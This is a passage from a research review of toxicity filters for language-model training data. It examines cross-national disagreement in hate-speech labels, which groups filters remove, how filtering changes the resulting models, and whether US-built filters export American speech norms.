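The random results had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the low agreement between South Africa and Singapore. But random groups disagreed on 19% of posts and country pairs on 21%, so most of the disagreement would remain if nationality made no difference. The comparison probably understates the effect of nationality, because each random group mixed people from several countries. A better baseline would compare two panels from the same country, which would require at least ten annotators per country for each post.

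*Multi3Hate* (2024) made a similar comparison using 300 memes, each in five languages, and 445 annotators. Average agreement between countries again differed significantly from agreement between random groups. But because the memes were translated, some of the difference could come from the wording.

CREHate avoids that problem, but Lee and colleagues recruited its American annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, its Singaporeans through Tictag, and everyone else through Prolific. Singapore's unusual labels could therefore partly reflect who works on Tictag. The panels also differed in age, with 3% of American annotators in their twenties compared with 73% of South Africans. Age made no significant difference to the labels overall, but none of these panels is a national sample.

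The instructions may also have exaggerated national differences. Annotators were told to consider how people of their nationality would see each post, so some votes may reflect a guess about other people's views instead of the annotator's own reaction.

Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts whose labels differed between countries and judged the likely reasons. Ambiguity, especially sarcasm, accounted for 44.3% of the reasons, and subjective matters, such as political opinions and tolerance of swearing, accounted for 37.5%. These are the researchers' interpretations, since they did not ask the annotators to explain their votes. They suggest that even when people read a post in the same language, without translation, some may misread it and others may disagree about what is acceptable.

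Agreement between countries also varied with the source of the posts, averaging 80.5% on the mostly American posts and 76.2% on those from the other four countries. A test that uses only American material may therefore overstate how much countries agree.

### D3CODE: eight regions and a questionnaire on moral values

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe a larger survey of 4,309 people in 21 countries, including Argentina, Brazil, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They grouped the countries into eight regions and recruited at least 500 people in each. All the participants said they read and wrote English well.

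The survey used 4,554 English comments from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets, which several pretraining filters also use. Half were likely to cause disagreement, 40% mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, and 10% contained moral language. Each participant rated 40 comments, including five harmless ones to check attention, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region.

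*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found significant differences in offensiveness ratings between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere, the paper's term for countries historically influenced by China. North America did not differ significantly from Western Europe.

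The largest gap, 0.39 points, is about a tenth of the scale and less than a third of the standard deviation of ratings within a region. With so many ratings, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Some countries differed more than the regions did. Average ratings were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, but below 0.6 in China. More than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, so their low ratings may partly reflect who took the survey.

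This design tests how strictly people in different regions judge the same English comments. Only half of the participants received a definition of extreme offensiveness, so it also tests whether a definition brings their judgments closer together. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among participants who received the definition, but they were still significant. The differences also remained when Davani and colleagues accounted separately for age, gender and socio-economic status.

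English speakers who take online surveys probably see more American media than most people in Egypt or Vietnam, so differences between whole populations could be larger than this sample shows. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Native speakers probably did not understand less, so people in other regions may have been more willing to guess, which would make their ratings less reliable.

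After rating the comments, participants answered 36 questions about their moral values. Davani and colleagues found that care (concern about harm to others) and purity (concern about bodily or spiritual contamination) partly accounted for the regional differences. A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the figure was 0.05. A country's average score on either value had no significant effect, although 21 countries are too few for a precise estimate.

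This doesn't prove that moral values cause people to take offence. Some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would raise both their moral scores and their offence ratings, and this habit varies between countries. Participants also answered the moral questions last, so the abusive comments they had just read may have influenced their answers.

### Disagreement within countries

In D3CODE, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Knowing that someone is Brazilian therefore does little to predict how strictly that person will judge a comment.

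National differences can still matter for a filter, because averaging many people's ratings reduces personal differences but not those that a whole country shares. For the average rating of *n* people from one country, the variation from these two sources is:

Variation = 39.5/*n* + 3.6

The first term is the contribution of individual annotators, and the second is the combined contribution of country and region. The two are equal when *n* is about 11. With 100 annotators, the first term falls to 0.4, while the second stays at 3.6.

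These shares mainly measure how strict people are in general. People in two countries could give the same average rating but object to completely different comments, and this calculation would not count that as a national difference.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalyzed eight datasets, including CREHate and D3CODE, to find culturally sensitive items. They sorted countries into four groups using the World Values Survey, which places societies on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably call it unsafe.

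By this measure, 10.9% of D3CODE items and 11.1% of CREHate items were culturally sensitive. Requiring more certainty reduced the overall share to about 3%. Some groups had only three votes on an item, so chance may account for part of the initial 11% or so.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether cultural background helps predict a person's ratings once their age, gender and, where available, ethnicity are known. It did in six of the eight datasets, but it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 4.6% on average, and by 1.1% in CREHate.

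Agreement within countries is often modest even when annotators know the local culture well. In CREHate, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) had two native speakers in each country rate how culturally sensitive its test items were there, and their agreement averaged 0.50 on a similar measure. In *GENDIS* (2026), local annotators labeled YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. They agreed more on whether a comment was about gender than on whether it was negative, and agreement varied by country.

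A country's majority label can also hide the views of the group that a post attacks. One CREHate post complained that Malays in Singapore act "holier than thou". The Australian and British panels called it hateful, but the Singaporean panel did not. About 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim, although roughly one in seven residents of Singapore is Malay and nearly all Malays there are Muslim. The Singaporean label may therefore mostly reflect what non-Malay Singaporeans think of the post.

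Outsiders sometimes rate abuse as more toxic than its targets do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that people outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than its members to posts about Asians, but higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Hiring annotators from the right country would not settle whether a filter should follow the ratings of the targeted group or those of outsiders.

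### American-made filters and American readers

A filter's country of origin doesn't reliably predict whose judgments it matches. Davani and colleagues compared the scores that Google's Perspective API gave the D3CODE comments with the majority vote in each region. The scores correlated better with votes from Latin America and the Arab countries than with those from North America or any other region, and least with votes from Oceania and the Sinosphere.

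Davani and colleagues suggest that this is because many crowdworkers, who label data for pay, live in poorer countries. The reason may also be statistical, because votes vary less in regions where people rate few comments as offensive, which can lower the correlation even if the classifier works equally well. In addition, Perspective measures toxicity, while the participants rated offensiveness.

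Language models that label text for filters show a similarly mixed pattern. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels matched the American panel's on 80.6% of the CREHate posts and the Singaporean panel's on 74.7%. But labels from GPT-3.5, also from an American company, matched the British panel's on 72.5% and the American panel's on 70.6%. Telling GPT-4 to judge whether a post was hateful in Singapore did not bring its labels closer to the Singaporean panel's. These results don't show how closely labels from Llama, which labelled the training data for Apertus's filter, would match each panel's.

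### Kinds of offence that differ

The examples below are labels people gave to text, not pages that a filter removed. They suggest what would happen if a US-built filter followed American judgments or vocabulary. Real filters do this only in part.

Readers disagree about whether comments on religion are offensive, but Americans are not always the more permissive side. Saakyan and colleagues describe a comment that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked when it would "wise up". They compared raters from secular and traditional countries, all with strong self-expression values. None of the eight secular-country raters considered the comment offensive, while all five traditional-country raters did. The secular group appears to include the United States. A filter that followed the secular group's judgments would remove too little by the traditional group's standards.

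Another D3CODE comment was about whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage could change "God's law". Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region called it offensive. Most in Western Europe, Oceania, the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa did not, so for them a filter based on North American labels would remove too much. As few as three people may have decided a region's vote on one comment, so neither example establishes a national norm.

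Attitudes to homosexuality also affect what people count as hate. One CREHate post congratulated Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters in the secular, self-expressive group, apparently the Australian, British and American panels, labelled it hateful, compared with one of five in what appears to be the Singaporean panel. A filter that followed American readers' judgments would remove a post that most of the Singaporean annotators did not label hateful, though gay readers in Singapore might well want it removed.

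A filter is likely to miss slurs that are known only locally. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled a post containing "abbos", an Australian slur for Aboriginal people, as hateful, but the American and Singaporean panels did not. American annotators did recognise hate in a post that used "pikey", a British slur for Travellers, perhaps because the sentence also mocked the person as uneducated, which a word list lacking the slur could not take into account.

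Insults about family and animals are hard to transfer between languages. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) describes training sessions in which annotators discussed the Urdu word for "dog" as an insult. An English-based list would probably omit the word and miss the insult, but adding it would make the filter remove pages about pets. The annotators also discussed *hijo de puta*, a strong insult in Spanish. Its usual English translation, "son of a bitch", can be fairly mild, so a filter that translates text before scoring it might underrate the insult.

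There are no comparable figures for offence involving rulers and caste. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate-speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, reports that Indonesian annotators reacted differently to some sentences about government because of local sensitivities. Most American-made filters detect sexual words or abuse of people and groups, so they would probably keep criticism of a ruler that some local readers find offensive. Removing it would satisfy those readers but could also delete legitimate political debate.

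Caste slurs are likely to get through as well, since the NLLB team found that lists starting from English had no natural place for them. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse differences by caste and that English comments probably contain little region-specific abuse. D3CODE therefore can't show how much Indian readers disagree about caste abuse, either with one another or with readers elsewhere.

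### Judgments that people share

Some kinds of text, such as direct threats and language that treats people as animals, may offend people almost everywhere. If so, a filter limited to such text could be built in one country and used in another with little disagreement about what is offensive.

A survey that Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed provides some evidence that people in different countries agree on what is harmful. People in eight countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India, Turkey and the United States, rated the severity of 66 kinds of harmful content. Under the low bar used for other datasets, every kind would have counted as unsafe. With a higher bar, only two were culturally sensitive. But the survey covered general topics, and people can agree that threats are harmful without agreeing on whether a particular sentence is a threat.

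Judgments of actual posts also suggest more agreement about violence. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports annotator agreement using kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kappa averaged 0.47 across languages when annotators sorted tweets into hate, offensive and neutral, and 0.67 when they decided whether hateful tweets were violent. It was 0.71 for adult content, which supports BigScience's decision to limit its word lists to pornography. These figures compare annotators working on the same language, so they show that violence and sexual content are easier to recognise, but they don't show that different countries agree on what counts as either.

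Labels differ across languages much more often for general toxicity than for more specific questions. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared the English labels in RTP-LX, the set of locally adapted and labelled prompts, with those from other languages and regions. The toxicity label differed in 54% of 7,400 pairs. Across all eight kinds of label, including toxicity, 22% differed. If each kind had the same number of pairs, the other seven would have differed about 17% of the time on average.

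People therefore seem to agree more when the question is narrower than "How toxic is this?" The 54% also overstates disagreement about whether to remove a text, because toxicity ratings that differ by only one level count as different labels. Some differences may come from adapting the text to another language.

Within a single dataset, too, people may agree that a text is abusive but disagree about how serious it is. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalysed HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the disagreement was only between "hate speech" and "offensive". That disagreement matters for a filter meant to remove only hate speech, but not for one meant to remove both.

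*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared online hate in three languages in Singapore. The targeted groups varied sharply by language, but the posts presented them as threats in similar ways and gave similar moral reasons for condemning them. However, language models labelled the posts, and applying the same categories in every language may have made the posts look more alike than they were. All the posts came from Singapore, so the similarity may not hold in other countries.

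None of these studies measures agreement about dehumanising language separately, but people who agree that it is offensive may still label the same post differently. One CREHate post is a joke that trees in Harlem, a historically Black neighbourhood of New York, provide free public transport. The joke compares Harlem's residents to monkeys, and every panel except South Africa's labelled it hateful. More than three-quarters of the South African annotators were Black, so they are unlikely to have found the comparison acceptable, but they may not have known what Harlem was. A filter trained on their labels would learn to keep the joke, even if they would have objected to it once someone explained it.

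## Does filtering carry one society's speech norms into deployed models?

Norm export is the claim that a filter or model imposes one society's judgments of acceptable speech on others. For toxicity filters, the argument has four premises:

1. The filter encodes one society's judgments about acceptable writing.
2. Using it changes which text remains in other languages.
3. The change survives into the behaviour of the finished model.
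4. People elsewhere who use the model have no say in the filter.

The conclusion depends on all four. For example, mC4's word lists blocked more than half of the Chinese text, mainly because they matched parts of harmless words. The loss was serious, but it did not carry over an American norm, because Americans had no objection to the missing pages.

Two papers support different parts of the argument. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that developers' values can enter a model through how they define data filters, and that most users have little influence over the model's design. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind report in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a toxicity classifier's biases can pass into a model trained on text the classifier filtered.

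Other papers give reasons to doubt that filtering has this effect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that safety tools from different parts of the world flagged mentions of similar groups, and concludes that the developer's home region does not explain the pattern. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that later training can reverse the effect of toxic text in the corpus.

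### Which American norm?

Some filters reflect one society's judgments more than others do. An American company compiled the core of mC4's word lists, and an American team wrote Perspective API's definition of toxicity. But CulturaX used a French website blocklist, and the Apertus filter combines Swiss engineering and instructions written in Paris with labels from an American model. Individuals also differ much more than countries do in what they find offensive, so no filter could match the judgments of all Americans.

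Some filters encode the preferences of a narrower group than a whole society. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) call filtering decisions normative and say that Perspective's training data reflects its annotators' values. They also cite a study of the quality filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3. The filter gave higher scores to writing from wealthier US postcodes, and its scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim. A filter like this favours one social class within the United States as well as one country over others.

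American law is a poor guide to what toxicity filters remove. The First Amendment prevents the US government from punishing most offensive speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court protected even the advocacy of violence, unless it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the court overturned the conviction of a man who had worn a jacket with a profane slogan in a courthouse. C4's filter would normally delete a legal article that quoted the slogan, because the filter uses Shutterstock's word list, which includes the profanity.

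Private companies can be much stricter, because the First Amendment doesn't bind them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, also protects websites that remove lawful material they consider objectionable. Companies often have commercial reasons to remove it. Advertisers may not want their products shown next to abuse, Shutterstock did not want obscenities in its search box, and newspapers used Perspective to keep readers from leaving their comment sections. If these filters export an American norm, it is closer to the moderation rules of companies that publish other people's words than to American free speech law.

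A US-built toxicity filter may not reflect the law in countries that restrict more speech. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States. A toxicity classifier might give a low score to a denial written in calm, academic prose and a high score to a forum post with a swear word. The filter could then keep the denial, which German law prohibits, and remove the forum post, which many German readers would accept.

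Company norms also change faster than filters. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and allowed some remarks about gender and immigration that it had previously removed. The classifiers that cleaned Dolma were trained on comments that Jigsaw published in 2018. A corpus builder who reuses them applies judgments that a particular group of annotators made in a particular period.

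### Which people the filters remove

In their comparison of seven filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested whether the filters remove mentions of some groups more than others. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and origin of the people named in five samples of about 103,000 pages. Their "post-colonial" category also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed.

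| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's Jigsaw classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
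| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters target toxic text, and all five removed mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men. They did not consistently remove mentions of non-Western people at a higher rate than mentions of Western people. Shutterstock's list removed more mentions of Western people, while Hatebase's removed more mentions of post-colonial people. Hatebase's most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", which appear in histories of slavery as well as in racist posts.

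Some of the gender gap may be intentional. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, and a filter meant to exclude pornography will remove many pages that name these performers.

Filtering had little overall effect on who appears in the text. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of mentions and post-colonial people for 16.1%. Based on the removal rates in the table, Shutterstock's list would change these shares to 21.2% and 16.2%. Women and non-Western people were scarce mainly because the sampled pages rarely named them and because Wikidata covers Western men better than other groups.

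In their 2026 follow-up, Stranisci and colleagues looked at words for nationalities and genders as well as named people. They compared four filters with three guardrails, models that check what users type into a deployed system and its replies. The guardrails were Llama-Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, and MD-Judge from a group of academic researchers.

| System | Sentences mentioning men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
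|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high because this part of the study used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They don't measure how often each system flags an ordinary sentence about women or transgender people.

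The same caution applies to the most extreme result. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, while Llama-Guard flagged only 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europeans. A few groups of near-identical adult advertisements could produce this gap. Dolma's classifier, by contrast, flagged only 8.1% of the Central American sentences.

Stranisci and colleagues interpret similarities between Llama-Guard, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge as a sign that safety tools are becoming alike whatever their origin. They describe the three guardrails as coming from different continents, but MD-Judge's developers worked mainly at a laboratory in Shanghai. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard also agreed more closely with each other (kappa of 0.60) than either did with Llama-Guard (0.34 and 0.30). Stranisci and colleagues attribute this difference to the guardrails' different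 lists of harms, but the results don't rule out an effect of region.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about a doctor scraping a wart to examine it. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong on the web. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators can't represent the range of views across countries.

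Both comparisons covered only English pages. They show that filters can change how often English text mentions particular groups, but they don't show how filters affect text in Korean or Yoruba.

### What filtered training does to a model

Welbl and colleagues trained English models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API. They then had each model write 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings from English web text. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

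It also shows the models' loss, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the words that actually come next. Loss is therefore a rough measure of how poorly a model handles a kind of text.

| Training text | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output after harmless openings | Toxic output after toxic openings | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without further filtering | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
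| Pages scoring up to 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Pages scoring up to 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Pages scoring up to 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering clearly changed how the models wrote. The same classifier filtered the training text and scored the output, so the team also asked people to rate some of the continuations. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic, but they followed instructions adapted from Perspective's and so applied a similar definition of toxicity.

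The strictest filter raised the loss on toxic text by 0.90, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 59% (*e*^(−0.90) ≈ 0.41). On the least toxic text, it fell by about 16%. A builder who filters for toxicity might accept the drop on toxic text, but the filter also made the model worse at harmless text about some groups.

Welbl and colleagues measured how extra toxicity filtering changed a language model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. Without the extra filtering, the loss was almost the same for sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering increased the loss more for women than for men. The increase was also larger for other ethnic groups than for European Americans, and largest for Hispanic Americans. In tweets, the loss was already higher for African American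 English than for white-aligned English (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

The strictest filter left 78 million pages, so some of the damage could come from having less text. The model trained on those pages showed no sign of overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. Its overall loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. A shortage of text alone would not obviously raise the loss more on sentences about women than on sentences about men, so the difference probably reflects which pages the filter removed.

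Longpre and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, training 28 English models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They also filtered with Perspective, but started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with Shutterstock's word list. Removing pages that scored above 0.7 cut the corpus by 14% and lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 1.2%. A threshold of 0.3 cut the corpus by 39% and performance by 2.7%.

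By contrast, removing the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores improved performance by 1.7%. The effect of filtering therefore depends on the kind of page removed. Models trained on strictly filtered text wrote the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues gave the models extra training for each test before measuring question answering and toxicity recognition. The differences remained, so they concluded that later training can reduce the effects of filtering but not remove them. However, the extra training taught specific tasks, which differs from the training that turns a model into an assistant and teaches it a company's rules.

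### Toxic text that made later training easier

Li and colleagues added toxic text to the corpus instead of removing it. They trained English models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so differences between the models were not due to having less clean text.

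They then applied several methods to make a model less toxic. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes, and preference training teaches it to favour better-rated answers. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Later treatment | C4 only, Toxigen | 10% 4chan, Toxigen | C4 only, RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan, RealToxicityPrompts |
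|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The benefit peaked when around 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and then declined. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising loss to 3.23 in the 4chan model and 2.88 in the C4-only model.

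Li and colleagues explain the result by how models represent concepts. A model's internal activity can be described as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. For a concept *i* with direction *v*ᵢ, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

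Entanglement = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*

Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is independent of all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept had high entanglement, which fell as the concept became more common in the training data. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on little abusive text may represent toxicity together with unrelated concepts. Steering the model away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

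Results from the larger models gave some support for this. A simple classifier that used a model's internal activity to identify toxic text was about one percentage point more accurate, on average, when 4chan posts made up 25% of the model's training text. This difference is small, so it may not account for the whole improvement in the table.

Other research has also found mixed results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising it and easier to train to behave well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an overview of research needs, notes that harmful text in a corpus has sometimes made models safer and sometimes less safe.

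How long the effects of filtering last may depend on the kind of content removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons left models without that knowledge, and the gap was hard to fill later. It contrasts this with toxicity filtering, which has not given lasting protection. A model can learn rudeness from many sources and later training can suppress it, but facts missing from the corpus are harder to supply. A toxicity filter's most lasting effect may therefore be missing information about a subject, such as gay life in a particular country, rather than a standard of politeness.

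A model that knows little about a group may simply give that group worse answers, without necessarily sharing the norms of whoever built the filter. This would complicate the idea that filtering exports norms.

### Missing experiments in other languages

All three experiments used only English, and their models were far smaller than today's leading ones. No published experiment appears to have changed only the toxicity filter for a non-English language and then measured the model's norms. The FinGPT comparison in Finnish and CulturaX's tests in German and Vietnamese come closest, but both changed more than the toxicity filter and neither measured norms.

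Researchers could test this directly in Korean by training four models, starting from the same mixture of Korean and English pages. For the Korean pages, one model would use no toxicity filter, one a US-built filter, and one a filter based on the judgments of a large Korean panel. For the fourth, researchers would randomly remove as many Korean pages as the US-built filter did, to show the effect of having less text. All four models would then go through the same assistant training.

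The researchers would need to measure more than toxicity scores. They could have the models judge posts on which Korean and American panels disagree, then compare their judgments with each panel's. They could also have Koreans rate the models' answers about subjects that the filter often removes. If the model trained with the US-built filter agreed with the American panel more often than the other three did, that would be good evidence of norm export. If it only gave less informed answers on some subjects, the filter would have reduced the model's coverage without changing its norms.

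### English dominance and company guidelines

A model could follow American norms even if nobody had filtered its training text. Among the older models that Longpre and colleagues list, non-English text made up 4% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, 7% for GPT-3 and 22% for Google's PaLM. A model that learns about manners almost entirely from English pages may apply English-speaking norms when it answers in Thai.

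Most filters change the amount of text very little compared with this imbalance. If 4% of a corpus is not in English and a filter removes 5% of that part, the share falls to 3.8%. The dominance of English therefore better explains a general tilt towards American or British norms. A filter could still strongly affect a narrow subject if most pages about it were among the 5% removed.

Later training is another plausible source of these norms. Companies train assistants on example answers and ratings that reflect written guidelines. Because this training comes last, it can override patterns learned from the corpus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes separate safety training on data aimed at "the principles by which the model should abide". Dan and colleagues warn that training on English speakers' preferences can cause problems when developers apply the results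 to other cultures.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that this later training can have a strong effect. On RealToxicityPrompts, adding 4chan posts to the corpus raised the toxicity score by 15 points, and preference training then lowered it by 33. GPT-4, an American model, supplied the ratings for that training, so preference training can also introduce American judgments. If toxic text in the corpus makes a model easier to retrain, removing the filter could make it easier for a company to impose its guidelines.

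*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that removing unsafe pictures from image generators' training data made the models safer, but that further training eroded the benefit. Image generators may behave differently from language models, so this is weak evidence about speech norms.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training corpus improved the model's behaviour more than only removing discussions of badly behaved ones. The paper studied how AI systems act, not how people should talk, but its result suggests that the text a developer adds can matter more than the text they remove.

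Added text can carry norms more directly than a filter. To prepare training data for SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) trained a classifier on labels from OpenAI models to score web pages for safety. They then used Meta's Llama 3.1 to rewrite unsafe pages as educational material. In one example, a caption about a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation between a parent and child. The parent explains that lynching is a painful part of "our history", although the caption was not written from an American point of view.

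Few readers in any country would object to the lesson, but the rewritten page presents it as a conversation within one American family. A model trained on many such pages would learn whose history counts as "ours". Deleting the caption would not have that effect. Maini and colleagues report that their full method reduced the success rate of attempts to make the model produce harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. The method combined filtering with rewritten pages, examples of refusals and warning tags, so this result does not measure the effect of filtering alone.

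### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't test whether a commercial model's filter carries one society's speech norms into the model without details of the filter. The large American developers said little about theirs in 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentioned safety classifiers that help keep harmful content out of the training data. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned safety filtering, and Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 mentioned deduplication and classification. None of these documents gave the filters' thresholds or the removal rate for each language, or identified who labelled the classifiers' training examples.

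The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a similar account in 2026. The model's developers removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, along with some personal data, and plan to add detection for individual harms. The section on safety filtering doesn't name the tools or state which languages they covered, so a reader can't tell whether a Swahili health page would have been kept.

Smaller and more open projects have published much more. The technical report for *Apertus* (2025) lists the languages its toxicity filter covered and the share of pages the filter removed. Maini and colleagues released their classifier and proposed that every dataset come with a "safety report card" showing how much harmful text of each kind it contains. The card would be more useful for checking whether filters export one society's norms if it also showed removal rates and human-checked errors by language.

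Companies have some reasons to keep their filters and corpora secret, since a detailed description of a filter could help spammers avoid it and the makeup of a corpus is commercially valuable. But a company could publish removal rates by language, or let outside speakers of each language read a sample of removed pages, without releasing the filter.

### How much say users have

Users mostly have no say in the speech norms of large commercial models, but they have more say in those of open ones. BigScience let speakers choose words and thresholds for ROOTS, but not the definition of toxicity. Anyone with enough computing power can also train an open model further on text from their own community. Ziems and colleagues mention this option, and settings that let a system remember a user's preferences, as ways for people to gain some control.

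A user can ask an assistant to write more casually, but can't use a setting to restore pages about local slang that the filter removed from the training data. Further training could supply such pages, if someone has collected them.

People who write web pages have even less say than people who use models. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people's text ends up in training data without their knowledge or consent. Someone whose page a filter removes is unlikely to find out, so corpus builders don't get complaints that might alert them to mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting members of affected groups about how a corpus represents them and publishing how often each word list flags text about different groups.

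### Shared minimum standards

Some content is reasonable to filter everywhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for making biological weapons. It argues that these filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having such content in its corpus.

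The objection that filters export one society's norms is weak against a standard this narrow, because societies that disagree about swearing or blasphemy still agree that child abuse is wrong. *Deep Ignorance* also suggests that filtering works best against specific dangerous knowledge. A common standard would help model developers in countries without the money to build their own filters, and would reduce the cost advantage of companies that don't filter.

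A filter can be inaccurate in some languages even when societies agree on what it should remove. A filter for child abuse material could wrongly remove survivors' accounts, court reports and advice for parents, and a classifier trained on English would probably make more of these mistakes in Amharic than in English. Developers could use the same definition of what to remove in every language and have speakers of each language test the filter.

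The list of targets could also grow. A government or company might propose adding extremism, misinformation or insults to religion, all of which countries define differently. A shared standard is easier to defend if each new category requires broad international agreement and a published justification.

### Whose local norms?

Developers could filter each language by local norms instead of US ones, but someone has to decide what those local norms are. If the government decides, it can use the filter to censor. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A corpus filtered under such rules could omit criticism of the ruling party, and users might never learn that the filtering caused the gaps in the model's answers.

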